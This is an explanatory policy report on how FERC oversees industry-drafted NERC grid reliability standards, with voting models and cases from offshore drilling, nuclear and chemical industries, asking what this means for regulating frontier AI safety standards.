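# Can a regulator make industry-drafted frontier AI safety standards stricter? The record of FERC and NERC

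## Background: how utilities came to draft their own binding rules, 1965 to 2006

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a private body that drafts and enforces the technical rules for keeping the power grid running in the United States and much of Canada. It is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), meaning that an industry pays for it and people from that industry write its rules under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Industry engineers draft the rules, known as reliability standards. The industry votes on each one, and FERC decides whether it becomes binding in the United States. FERC may also send a draft back or order NERC to produce a standard on a specific subject, but it may not write the standard itself.

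FERC and NERC have worked this way since 2006, and their record bears on an open question in artificial intelligence: if the firms bound by a safety rule also draft it, can a regulator make it stricter than they would like? In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). People cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) say the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills in Congress would instead create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluations regime and would let the government block dangerous models.

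Much of the argument is over who should write two kinds of rule. An evaluation requirement sets out which dangerous abilities or behaviors a developer must test for, how, and when. For example, a developer might have to measure, before releasing a model, whether it can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. A mitigation requirement sets out which safeguards must be in place once a test shows a given level of risk. If the model can break into the network, the developer might have to limit access to vetted customers and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft before releasing it. Writing either kind of rule well takes close knowledge of how the models behave, and the companies hold much of that knowledge. Utilities made the same argument about the grid, and Congress largely accepted it.

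### Voluntary rules and the 2003 blackout

Utilities started writing common rules as they linked their networks. In 1962 they set up an informal committee to write voluntary "operating guides" for connected transmission systems. After the Northeast blackout of 1965, the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, recommended something more organized, and in 1968 the industry formed the National Electric Reliability Council, which later became NERC. According to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, a history by two FERC attorneys (First and Faugust, 2025), the Council developed voluntary reliability criteria from those its member organizations submitted, and compliance depended on peer pressure and mutual self-interest.

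Self-interest gave utilities good reason to keep the grid reliable. On an interconnected grid, one company's failure can black out its neighbors and damage their equipment, so each had a reason to watch the others. Rick Sergel, who ran NERC from 2005 to 2009, described the grid as "only as strong as its weakest link." Macey, Welton and Wiseman, three law professors who are critics of NERC, point out in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that most utilities were also regulated monopolies that could recover the cost of reliability investments from their customers, plus a generous return. They caution that accountability may never have been as clear as this account implies, and that market participants gave the same account when they lobbied for private governance and against more federal oversight.

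Competition weakened the arrangement in the 1990s. Companies that had cooperated as monopolies now had rivals, and an independent generator could not recover the cost of extra reliability through regulated rates. In January 1997 the Department of Energy convened a task force on reliability in a competitive industry. Its interim report that July urged Congress to clarify FERC's authority over a self-regulating reliability organization. The Council's own panel reached a similar conclusion in December. It recommended turning the Council into an independently governed body, under federal oversight, with authority to set, measure and enforce mandatory standards. The panel wanted to keep self-regulation for the sake of technical competence. Fifteen of the twenty-eight recommendations in the task force's final report, issued in September 1998, concerned converting the Council into a self-regulating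 reliability organization.

First and Faugust write that the Council borrowed heavily from the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) system of self-regulatory organizations, in which bodies such as stock exchanges and the National Association of Securities Dealers police their own members. (FINRA, the association's successor, is reportedly also the model for the AI developers' planned body (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).) Unlike the SEC, which can amend its self-regulators' rules, FERC would get no power to amend reliability standards.

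The Council also led the drafting of the legislation that would give it legal force. Agreement took some time, mostly because of disputes over regional arrangements and the balance between state and federal authority. NERC's board approved a consensus text on February 1, 1999. The coalition behind it included the trade associations of investor-owned utilities, public power companies, rural cooperatives and independent generators, a group representing large industrial customers, and Enron. Sponsors put the language into several bills over the next few years, but Congress passed none of them.

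On August 14, 2003, another blackout in the Northeast cut off power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost roughly $10 billion. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the outage. This gave the stalled legislation the political push it had lacked. On August 8, 2005, Congress enacted the Energy Policy Act, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. According to First and Faugust, Congress adopted NERC's consensus language almost verbatim, so the industry had supplied most of the statute under which it would draft its rules.

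The investigators' finding is strong evidence for making rules mandatory, since companies broke existing rules and nobody had the power to punish them. It is much weaker evidence about who should write the rules, because a company can break a strict rule as easily as a lax one. FERC also saw some problems with the standards themselves, and its 2004 policy statement responding to the investigation addressed the need to revise them quickly. Congress still left the drafting to the industry, but had FERC review the quality of the drafts at the end of the process.

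### FERC's powers under section 215

FERC's first power is to choose who drafts the standards. Section 215 (16 U.S.C. § 824o) allows it to certify a single national "Electric Reliability Organization," and it certified NERC in 2006. An applicant must be able to develop and enforce standards that provide "an adequate level of reliability." Its rules must keep it independent of the grid's users, owners and operators, while giving them fair representation in the choice of directors and ensuring balanced decision-making in its committees. These conditions conflict somewhat, and NERC's structure is a compromise between them, with an industry vote overseen by an independent board.

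NERC must file each proposed standard with FERC, which may approve it if it finds the standard "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest." Once approved, the standard binds every user, owner and operator of the bulk-power system, which includes generators and high-voltage lines but not the local wires that run to homes and shops.

FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when judging a draft's content, but Congress did not say how much weight is due. The phrase clearly requires less than deference, because the same sentence bars FERC from deferring at all on a standard's effect on competition. Under this rule, a FERC engineer who thinks a threshold is too lax still starts at a disadvantage against the NERC team that chose it, and the commissioners need a reasoned case for siding with their own staff.

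When FERC disapproves a standard in whole or in part, it must remand the standard to NERC for further consideration. Even if FERC objects to only one of ten requirements, it cannot reword that requirement and put the corrected text into force. A standard takes effect only on approval, so a remand leaves the old rule in place in the meantime, or no rule at all if the subject is new. A regulator that thinks a draft is too weak therefore has to consider whether it is still better than what the grid has now.

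FERC can also act before any draft exists. On its own initiative or in response to a complaint, it may order NERC to submit a new or modified standard that addresses "a specific matter." FERC calls such an order a directive and still uses this power regularly. In July 2026, FERC (2026) invoked it in an order on data centers and other large computing loads, which also gave NERC until March 1, 2027 to file a work plan for further standards on the subject. How specific a directive may be is a delicate question, because an order to "address cold weather" would leave NERC nearly all the choices that decide how strict a rule is, while one that named the temperature, the equipment and the deadline would come close to drafting the rule.

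NERC may fine a company that violates an approved standard, after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. NERC must file the penalty with FERC, which may uphold, change or cancel it. The fine can take effect no sooner than the thirty-first day after that filing. FERC may also bring its own case, even against a company that is only about to commit a violation. Any penalty must bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to fix it. A fine can make a company follow an approved standard, but it can't make the company do more than the standard requires.

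Section 215 does not give FERC the power to write or amend a reliability standard. By contrast, FERC may itself propose a change to NERC's internal rules, including those for how NERC makes standards, such as its voting procedure. The change takes effect once FERC has given notice, heard comments and found that it meets the statutory test. If NERC is slow to comply with a FERC order, FERC may also take whatever action is "necessary or appropriate" against it to ensure compliance, though Congress did not specify what that action might be.

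### From request to binding rule

NERC proposed CIP-003-11, a recent cybersecurity standard, because an attacker might strike many "low-impact" facilities at once, with a combined effect much greater than that of losing any one of them (FERC, *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11*, 2026).

A NERC standard begins as a written request, which anyone may submit. NERC's Standards Committee, whose members the industry elects, decides whether to take it up and appoints a drafting team, largely of people who do the work that the standard will govern. In Order 672, the 2006 rule on how it would apply section 215, FERC wrote that the first version should come from people in the industry "with a high level of technical expertise."

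The team then posts its draft for public comment, and the vote usually falls in the last days of the comment period. A timetable from Texas RE (2026), the regional body that enforces the standards in Texas, shows this sequence for a change to NERC's procedures rather than a standard. Comments ran from August 26 to October 26, 2026. Voters could join the ballot pool, the group that votes on a particular proposal, until October 9, and they voted from October 16 to 26.

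Joining is fairly easy. Under NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) there may be no financial barriers to taking part, and nobody has to belong to a particular organization. Voters register in one of ten segments:

1. transmission owners
2. regional transmission organizations and independent system operators, which run the grid across large areas
3. load-serving entities, which supply power to customers
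4. utilities that depend on others' transmission lines
5. generators
6. brokers, aggregators and marketers
7. large electricity users
8. small electricity users
9. government bodies, including state regulators
10. the regional reliability entities

To pass, a draft needs ballots from at least 75 percent of the ballot pool, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of the weighted segment vote in favor. NERC calculates the weighted vote by finding the share of yes votes among the yes and no votes in each segment, then averaging these shares across the segments in which anyone voted yes or no.

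The weighting can change the result a good deal. NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) gives an invented case in which 480 of the pool's 496 members return a ballot, a quorum of 96.8 percent. There are 346 yes votes and 116 no votes, so a simple count gives 75 percent in favor. But the transmission owners, who vote 200 to 40 in favor, carry the same weight as the generators, who vote 7 to 10. The yes shares of the eight voting segments add up to 5.491, and dividing by eight gives 68.6 percent, just enough to pass. A single generator's vote moves the outcome about fourteen times as much as a single transmission owner's.

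NERC's manual forbids any two interests to dominate the process and any one to defeat a proposal, and weighting the segments equally serves that purpose. If all ten segments vote and three are unanimously opposed, a draft with unanimous support in the other seven still passes with 70 percent, but it fails if a fourth segment is also unanimously opposed. The formula does nothing to bring in people who stay away, though. In NERC's example, the large and small electricity users cast no yes or no votes, so those two segments drop out of the calculation and the other eight decide the result.

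These thresholds have been stable. NERC (2008) reported the same 75 percent and two-thirds to FERC in the second year of binding rules. The steps around the vote have changed more. In 2008 NERC had to hold another ballot, called a "recirculation" ballot, whenever a voter opposed the first version and sent in comments. FERC has since approved amendments that let a drafting team finish without a final ballot, allow comment periods to vary in length, and let the Standards Committee end a project that clearly will not reach consensus, according to JD Supra's *FERC Approves Potential Reduction of Stakeholder Input in Reliability Standard Development*.

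NERC's board has also set up a task force to make a larger change, an overhaul of the whole procedure for developing standards. The resulting white paper (NERC, 2025) opens with a chapter titled "The Need for Transformational Change in Standards Development." The board accepted the task force's final recommendations in February 2026. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that they include a review of priorities twice a year, faster tracks for urgent projects and a simpler ballot. *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* (Curry) reports that a body of around 24 members would vote, replacing the large pool that forms anew for each draft. Some utilities worry that the faster process will lower quality and that fewer of them will have a say. This proposal was on the October 2026 ballot.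 It cannot take effect without FERC's approval, and until then the ten segments and the two thresholds still apply.

A draft that passes goes to NERC's board of trustees. If the board adopts it, NERC files it with FERC, which approves or remands it. FERC published its approval of CIP-003-11 in March 2026, effective May 26. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported that as of mid-October 2026 the first standards for data centers, which would cover computing loads of 50 megawatts or more that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or above, had passed their final ballot but still needed the votes of the board and FERC.

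The order of these steps strongly affects how strict the rules are. The ballot comes before the board and FERC act, so FERC ordinarily sees only drafts that have already won two-thirds of the weighted vote. Those drafts already reflect any concessions the drafting team made to reach that threshold.

### The "lowest common denominator" test

In Order 672, issued in 2006 before it had any NERC standards to review, FERC explained what it would accept. *FERC's Criteria for Approving Reliability Standards (from Order 672)*, a NERC document, reprints the passage. In paragraph 328, FERC conceded to the industry that a standard "does not necessarily have to reflect the optimal method, or 'best practice,'" if that would mean ignoring cost or how a region has built its grid, though the standard should achieve its goal effectively and efficiently.

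Under paragraph 329, a standard "must not simply reflect a compromise" in NERC's process "based on the least effective North American practice" if that practice "does not adequately protect Bulk-Power System reliability." FERC called the least effective practice the "lowest common denominator." It promised to give due weight to NERC's expertise but said it would "not hesitate to remand" a standard it found inadequate.

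FERC allowed NERC to adopt the practice of the least careful companies as long as that practice adequately protected the grid. Say that some utilities inspect a piece of equipment every two years, others every four, and the least careful every six. A six-year rule is a lowest common denominator in the everyday sense, but it would pass if inspections every six years were enough to prevent failures. To reject it, FERC would have to show that six years is too long, not just that most of the industry inspects more often. Neither Congress in section 215 nor FERC in these paragraphs defined adequate protection, so each case depends on engineering judgment, and FERC must give due weight to NERC's.

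The next paragraph is stricter, and a little hard to reconcile with the first. NERC may consider a company's size and the cost of compliance. But it should not propose a standard that would achieve "less than excellence in operating system reliability" solely to spare companies reasonable expenses, and a small owner must bear the cost of each standard that applies to it. Excellence is a higher bar than adequacy. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the paragraphs is to let cost be one reason among several for stopping short of best practice, but never the only reason. FERC did not say this explicitly, and a commissioner could find support for either a strict or a lenient reading.

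Some commenters also wanted FERC to presume that a standard met the legal test if it came out of a process certified by the American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies across US industry. FERC refused. It agreed with the Edison Electric Institute, the investor-owned utilities' own association, that a stakeholder process could still produce a standard that discriminated or harmed competition. But it warned companies that it would have little sympathy for objections from anyone who had chosen not to take part in NERC's process. Outsiders who thought a draft too weak were expected to make their case first to NERC's drafting team and ballot pool. If FERC remanded the draft, it would go back to NERC too.

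## Why an industry vote tends to produce weak rules, and which powers could change that

Whoever writes a proposal has an advantage over people who can only accept or refuse it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this advantage for a public agency that wants the largest possible budget and puts a single figure to the voters. If they refuse it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets in advance. Voters can't choose the budget they would like best because the agency doesn't offer it, so a majority will approve any figure it likes at least as well as the fallback. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the agency can get. In one of the paper's examples, a highway department can win approval for a more expensive replacement bridge if the old one is in bad shape, even though the old bridge's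 condition should have no bearing on the new one's size.

An industry ballot on a safety rule works in much the same way, except that the drafter may want a weaker rule than the public does, and a regulator has to approve the result.

### Nine firms and a rule

Suppose that a rule's strictness can run from 0 to 10. The present rule is at 2 and the agency wants 9. Nine firms vote. Firm 1 wants a rule of 1, Firm 2 wants a rule of 2, and so on up to Firm 9. Most firms want a weaker rule than the agency does because a firm pays for all of its own precautions but only part of the damage from an accident. Everyone prefers the option closer to their ideal, and a firm votes yes if a draft and the present rule are equally close. A draft needs six votes to pass, which is NERC's two-thirds threshold without its division of voters into segments.

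If all nine firms had to agree, the least careful firms would set the rule for everyone. No rule above 2 could pass, because Firm 1 and Firm 2 would vote against it.

A draft needs six votes, so it can pass without Firms 1, 2 and 3 but needs every firm from 4 up, which makes Firm 4's vote decisive. If Firm 4 writes the draft, it will propose its ideal, 4, which passes easily. If independent staff as strict as the agency write it instead, they would prefer 9, but Firm 4 would vote against that because 9 is five points from its ideal and the present rule is only two points away. The strictest rule the staff can pass is 6, which is as far above Firm 4's ideal as the present rule is below it. Changing the drafter therefore moves the rule from 4 to 6 without any firm changing its mind or the agency gaining new powers.

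The voting threshold matters about as much. If five votes were enough, Firm 5 would cast the deciding vote, and strict staff could get a rule of 8. FERC's power to propose changes to NERC's voting procedure could therefore be important.

The present rule also matters, as it does for the bridge. Firm 4 would accept anything up to 8 if there were no rule now (a 0), but nothing above 5 if the present rule were 3. A strict drafter therefore does best on a subject with no existing rule. But a regulator reviewing a lax draft is weakest there, because almost any rule is better than none.

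### What a remand, a directive and a backstop add

Suppose Firm 4 drafts a rule of 4 and the ballot passes it. An agency that can only remand must choose between 4 and the present rule of 2, so it will accept the 4. It would also have accepted a 3. Its veto is much more useful against weakening. If the present rule were 7, Firms 1 through 6 would vote to cut it to 5, and the agency could keep it at 7 by refusing the change.

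A directive helps when the people who control the drafting would rather leave the rule alone, but it can't make firms vote for the version the agency wants. Firm 2 is content with the present rule and would never start a project to change it, so a directive forces it to act. If the agency orders only a stronger rule, a draft of 3 complies. If it orders a 7, the draft gets five of the six votes it needs and fails, because Firm 4 is still closer to the present rule.

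The result changes a lot if the agency has a backstop rule power, which lets it write the rule itself when the industry's draft falls short. Suppose the staff time and political trouble of writing a rule of 9 would offset 2 points of its value to the agency. The agency would then be just as happy with a 7 from the industry, so it will accept a 7 and overrule anything lower. The firms know that a failed ballot now leads to a rule of 9, so Firm 4, which would have voted against a 7 when the alternative was 2, votes for it. The draft passes with eight votes, and the agency never has to write a rule. The power is only worth having if using it isn't too much trouble. If writing the rule offset 5 points, the agency would settle for a 4, which Firm 4 would have offered anyway.

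*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) found the same pattern in a model of enforcement. In the model, a self-regulatory organization acts in its members' interest, so it investigates fraud less often than customers would choose. When the government threatens to enforce the rules itself, the organization investigates more, but only enough to keep the government out. A laboratory experiment, *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, supported the model's predictions. Both works concern policing members, but an industry body that drafts rules has the same reason to make them only strict enough to keep the government out.

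Section 215 lets FERC remand a proposed standard and direct NERC to draft one on a given subject, but it does not let FERC write the standard itself. Based on these numbers, FERC should be good at preventing standards from getting weaker and at getting drafts on subjects it names, but it should have trouble getting standards stricter than the deciding voters will accept.

### What the example leaves out

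The agency in the example knows exactly how strict each draft is. Real regulators often don't, so they may mistake a 4 for a 7. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) describes how an approver who can't judge a proposal may also reject a good one. In the paper's main example, a proposer picks one of eight feasible policies, and the approver can judge the chosen policy only a quarter of the time. The proposer offers something that benefits both sides in about 84 percent of cases. An approver who can't judge the offer still accepts it only about 17 percent of the time, because it knows that the proposer had eight policies to choose from and may have picked one that benefits only itself. Overall, about a third of proposals pass. Giving the approver more expertise can leave both sides better off, mainly because more good proposals pass. An agency short of engineers might therefore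 reject sound drafts as well as accept weak ones, though FERC's duty to give NERC's expertise "due weight" probably pushes it toward acceptance.

A rule that an agency intended to be stricter than the industry's may still protect people less if the agency has misunderstood the equipment. In *Allocating lawmaking powers* (Grajzl and Murrell, 2007), the central trade-off in self-regulation is that producers can adapt rules more easily as circumstances change, but putting them in charge gives them more power in bargaining with the government. In the paper's model, the case for delegation is stronger the more uncertain a law's effects are, and weaker the more producers and consumers differ in what they want. Frontier AI probably combines high uncertainty with a wide gap between what producers and consumers want, so the model does not settle who should draft its rules.

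The example has one vote and one decision, whereas FERC and NERC have dealt with each other for two decades. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) examines what happens when a proposer who is unsure of the vetoer's preferences can make repeated offers. The vetoer then has a reason to refuse offers it prefers to the present rule, in the hope of better ones. An agency could remand a draft at 4 to convince Firm 4 that it will accept only a stricter one. But the agency still could not get a rule stricter than 6, because every new draft has to win the same ballot. The rule would also stay at 2 while everyone waited.

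Firms can also sue. Suppose there were an even chance that a court would strike down the agency's rule of 9 and leave the 2 in place. An agency that weighed those odds would settle for a 3.5, so the risk of losing in court would cancel the benefit of the backstop. But after a disaster, pressure from politicians and the public may make it much easier for an agency to act, or frighten the firms into wanting stricter rules.

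### Offshore drilling

The American Petroleum Institute (API) is the oil and gas industry's main lobbyist and also writes its technical standards. The Interior Department, which regulated offshore drilling, had long adopted many of those standards as federal regulations. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster criticized API's standards in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report. Industry officials had told the commission that API's proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator," or what almost all operators could easily achieve. Federal rules set no meaningful requirements on some critical subjects, including cementing a well, testing the cement, and the negative-pressure test, which checks whether oil and gas can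 leak into the well.

This looks much like the nine-firm example under something close to unanimity, and the commission described API as a "consensus-based organization." But the Interior Department, unlike FERC, could write its own rules. The example therefore predicts strict standards unless that power was hard to use, which it evidently was. The department had too little technical expertise and could not match the industry's salaries to hire more. Early in the 2000s it began trying to require every company to have a complete safety management system, but API resisted. The department adopted the requirement only in October 2010, after the spill, when it incorporated a recommended practice that API had developed in 1993. So the industry had been able to draft a useful standard but had not wanted the government to make it binding.

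API rejected the criticism. In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, Van Ryan (2011) reported that API's Erik Milito accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" over a single accident. But the commission also had evidence that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. That makes it hard to blame the nature of the work, but it doesn't separate the effect of API's standards from that of other differences between the two systems.

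Many of the later improvements came from the government. The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) lists a new regulator focused solely on safety, the mandatory safety systems and new rules on well control. According to Safety and Health Magazine's *More than a decade after Deepwater Horizon*, the same review found "little evidence" that companies were working together on safety culture.

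### When firms want strict rules

Nuclear operators did work together. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they realized that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. The main study of their cooperation, *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees), is named for this shared risk. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

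According to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO sends a team of about 20 people, some permanent staff and others on loan from other utilities, to each site every two years. The team grades the site from 1 to 5, and once a year INPO's president reads out every grade to the utilities' chief executives in private. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why at the meeting. A good grade also lowers the plant's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer. In the 1980s, INPO's inspectors found pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down, INPO harshly criticized its owner's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Over three decades, the industry cut its collective radiation accident rates to a sixth of their 1980s level. Critics such as the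 Union of Concerned Scientists have said some INPO inspections were not rigorous enough.

In the nine-firm example, a shared danger of this kind makes the firms want stricter rules. If each firm wanted a rule three points stricter than before (up to the maximum of 10), the deciding firm would draft a 7 without any pressure from the agency, which is as strict a rule as the backstop achieved.

But INPO was also under pressure from an agency, the NRC, which writes binding rules for nuclear plants and can revoke a license. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites earlier research arguing that a constant threat of more regulation is crucial to sustaining such a system. So although INPO is good evidence that an industry can push its members beyond the legal minimum, it is rather weak evidence that an industry would do so without a regulator.

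The chemical industry tried something similar with weaker enforcement. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies' share prices also fell when a company with related operations had an accident, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. In 1989 the US trade association created Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt but that no outsider checked. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical firms through 1996. Members had started out dirtier than other firms in their sectors, and they improved no faster. In some estimates they improved more slowly, though that result disappears when the analysis controls for fixed differences between firms. The association had not expelled anyone for failing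 to follow the code. Yet share prices fell less after other companies' accidents once the program began, so members got some of the benefit of a better reputation without reducing their emissions any faster than their competitors.

AI developers may be in a similar position. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that one developer's catastrophe could devastate the whole industry, which gives the others a reason to want it to be careful. But each developer also has a strong incentive to skimp on safety, since its competitors would bear much of the damage to the industry's reputation. Whether developers act more like the nuclear operators or the chemical companies probably depends on who can check their work and punish them.

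Firms may also want strict rules for a worse reason, to hurt their competitors. A $10 million test is a minor expense for a giant company but may put a small one out of business. Economists have long worried about this in the professions. Grajzl and Murrell cite a 1979 paper by Hayne Leland, which found that self-regulating groups set quality standards too high, and later work in which a self-regulating profession shrinks below its ideal size. The AI company Cohere has already raised concerns about a cartel.

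Whether large firms can impose such rules depends on who votes. When all nine firms in the example have a vote, any four can block a draft. If Firms 7, 8 and 9 were the largest and formed their own body, two of the three could pass a rule of 8. If that rule bound the whole industry, the other six firms would have no vote on it. The rule would be strict, but it might require whatever small firms found hardest to afford rather than what made accidents less likely.

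## Directives and the industry vote that blocked one, 2007 to 2010

In April 2006, NERC asked FERC to approve its first 107 standards, while admitting that they needed significant improvement. On March 16, 2007, in Order 693, FERC approved 83 of them and left the other 24 pending. It also ordered changes to 56 of the 83, or about two-thirds.

FERC could have remanded those 56 standards instead, but while NERC redrafted them, the grid would have had only the voluntary rules that companies had broken before the 2003 blackout. FERC gave essentially this reason ten months later in Order 706, which approved the first cybersecurity standards. An advisory body for the western grid had asked FERC to remand them with general guidance. *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), the text of that order, rejects the request because a remand would cause "significant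 delays" in getting mandatory rules. As in Order 693, FERC treated the approval and the directive as separate actions, so companies had to follow the approved text while NERC revised it.

Approving a weak standard and asking for improvements later protects the grid sooner, but the nine-firm example suggests that it also gives companies less reason to vote for the improvements. With the present rule at 2, a strict drafter could get a 6 through the ballot. Once the agency approves a 4, Firm 4 has exactly the rule it wants and will vote against anything stricter.

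NERC worried that FERC's directives would be too specific. It asked FERC to name the problem to solve and leave the numbers and wording to the drafting teams. FERC largely agreed. It wrote in Order 693 that a directive should leave room for viable alternatives, and that NERC could propose a different approach if it showed that its approach would address FERC's concern as efficiently and effectively as FERC's own.

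FERC gave way on some technical points too. Its staff thought the draft rule on keeping trees away from power lines was too lax, and tree contacts had contributed to earlier blackouts. NERC replied that the staff's alternative would impose "an exorbitant and unnecessary burden," and FERC sided with NERC. FERC also limited fines during the first six months to the more serious violations. Neither NERC nor any major company asked FERC to reconsider the order. In *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC?*, Moot calls this the "high-water mark for collegiality" between the regulator and the industry. He was FERC's general counsel and chief of staff during part of this period, and later represented utilities.

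Order 693 alone required hundreds of separate changes. By 2010, NERC had dealt with about 175 of FERC's roughly 550 directives, not counting those on how to grade the seriousness of violations.

### Loopholes in the first cybersecurity standards

FERC approved the eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in Order 706 on January 18, 2008. They covered areas such as staff training, physical security, electronic access and recovery plans. The standards formed a fairly complete program on paper, but the drafters had included phrases that let companies decide how much of it to follow.

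Companies were to apply each standard using "reasonable business judgment." US courts apply a similar rule to company directors, generally leaving their decisions alone unless there was fraud, bad faith or gross negligence. NERC cited that case law in its guidance and promised companies "a significant degree of flexibility." An auditor who found a poorly protected control system might therefore have struggled to prove a violation if managers had decided that protecting it wasn't worth the money.

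FERC objected that a company's own business interests were the wrong test, since an attack on one utility's system can affect the entire grid. It ordered NERC to remove the phrase before compliance audits began in 2009. NERC and the rural cooperatives' association agreed with the change. Tampa Electric warned that companies might have to buy expensive controls that added little security. FERC replied that companies could still weigh costs and choose the solutions that suited them.

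Some requirements also let a company skip a step if it documented an "acceptance of risk." For example, it could leave an unused network port open if it judged the port insignificant. FERC called this "an uncontrolled exception from compliance" and ordered NERC to remove it as well. The public power associations reasonably objected that a badly tested software patch can crash a control system, so installing it may be riskier than leaving the flaw in place. FERC relied instead on an exception for steps that were not technically feasible. It interpreted "feasible" to include whether a step was safe and operationally reasonable, but it wanted companies to document each exception and get approval from NERC or a regional body.

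The biggest gap was probably in CIP-002, which told each company to identify its own "critical assets," such as important substations or power plants, using its own method for assessing risk. The company then had to list the computers and networks those assets depended on. The other seven standards protected only what was on the list, so a company that listed nothing had to protect very little. In Order 706, FERC told NERC to give companies more guidance on the method and required someone outside the company to review its list.

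In *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), NERC's chief security officer told the industry how companies were using this freedom. Only 31 percent of the companies that responded to a survey covering the second half of 2008 had identified a critical asset, and only 23 percent had identified a critical cyber asset. The figure for critical assets was 29 percent among companies that owned or operated generators and just under 63 percent among transmission owners.

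Assante expected some low numbers, since many small companies own nothing very important to the grid. But he suspected that others had started by assuming nothing was critical and then added items to the list. He suggested they instead assume everything was critical until they could show otherwise. Utilities were used to planning for the loss of their single most important piece of equipment, but an intelligent attacker could take over many devices at several substations at once. An attacker could also misuse equipment rather than just disable it, which a company might overlook if it considered only equipment failure.

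FERC's chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, called the results a "significant concern" when Representative Edward Markey asked about them. But he also cautioned that the survey counted a small company the same as one with many power plants (Wellinghoff, 2009, *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter*). The 29 percent of generation companies might have owned much more than 29 percent of the country's generating capacity. So the survey is good evidence that CIP-002 allowed most companies to report nothing, but it can't show how much of the grid went unprotected as a result.

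NERC asked companies to look at their lists again, and in December its *CIP Compliance Process Bulletin* (2009) told them not to wait for the next version of the standards to do so. The changes FERC had ordered took much longer. In 2012 FERC was still waiting for standards that fully complied with Order 706, and it gave NERC until March 31, 2013 to submit them.

### The ballot pool rejects a directive

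One directive in Order 693 concerned FAC-008-1, a standard on facility ratings. A facility rating is the most power that a line, transformer or other piece of the grid can safely carry, and it depends on the weakest component. FERC wanted owners to identify that component and, for critical facilities, to calculate how much the rating would rise if that component were no longer the limit.

Suppose the switch on a critical line can carry 800 megawatts, the cable 820 and everything else 1,000. The line's rating is 800, and FERC wanted the owner to report that a better switch would add only 20. The switch may be able to carry 850 megawatts for an hour, so in an emergency an operator who knows only about the switch might allow that much. That would overload the cable, and its protective equipment might disconnect the line when it is most needed.

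Before FERC issued Order 693, several companies objected that this information "promotes commercial use of the grid" and had more to do with access to transmission lines than with reliability. It does have commercial uses, because it shows where a cheap repair would let more power through. FERC answered that operators needed it too, and that nobody would have to invest in new equipment. The companies could have formally asked FERC to reconsider the order by requesting a rehearing, but none did.

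An industry drafting team wrote a new version, FAC-008-2, with the change FERC wanted in Requirement R7. In November 2008 the draft won 70.01 percent of the weighted vote, above the two-thirds threshold. Because some no votes came with reasons, NERC had to hold a second, "recirculation" ballot. Some of the objectors again argued that R7 was about business rather than reliability. The drafting team replied that it had to comply with a final directive "regardless of the opinion of the drafting team or the industry," unless complying would harm reliability.

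In the second ballot, in December, support fell to 57.37 percent, so the draft failed and the project ended. Votes from the first ballot carried over unless a member changed them, so many voters must have switched sides. In January 2009, NERC's Standards Committee started a new project using the same draft without R7, and told the drafters to "consider" FERC's directives. NERC's board adopted a version without R7 in May 2010.

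When FERC certified NERC in 2006, it already worried that a minority could use the two-thirds rule to block stricter standards. NERC defended the rule, and in 2007 FERC let it stand. But FERC reserved the right to revisit the rule if voters started rejecting standards in order to approve weaker ones later, which is very close to what happened with FAC-008.

R7 was a request for information from owners and did not require them to replace any components. If a directive that mild could fail, a costly one might have much more trouble. NERC could fairly say that this was one failure among hundreds of directives, but the number of failed ballots probably understates the problem. Wellinghoff had told Markey that drafting teams know they need two-thirds of the vote and may weaken a standard before the vote. If they do, most of the effect would not show up in the number of failed ballots.

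### The orders of March 18, 2010

FERC responded on March 18, 2010, in one of a group of nine reliability orders. Moot reads the group as close to a vote of no confidence in NERC. In other orders in the group, FERC set deadlines for overdue standards, proposed to reject NERC's interpretation of a planning standard, and proposed to remand a standard.

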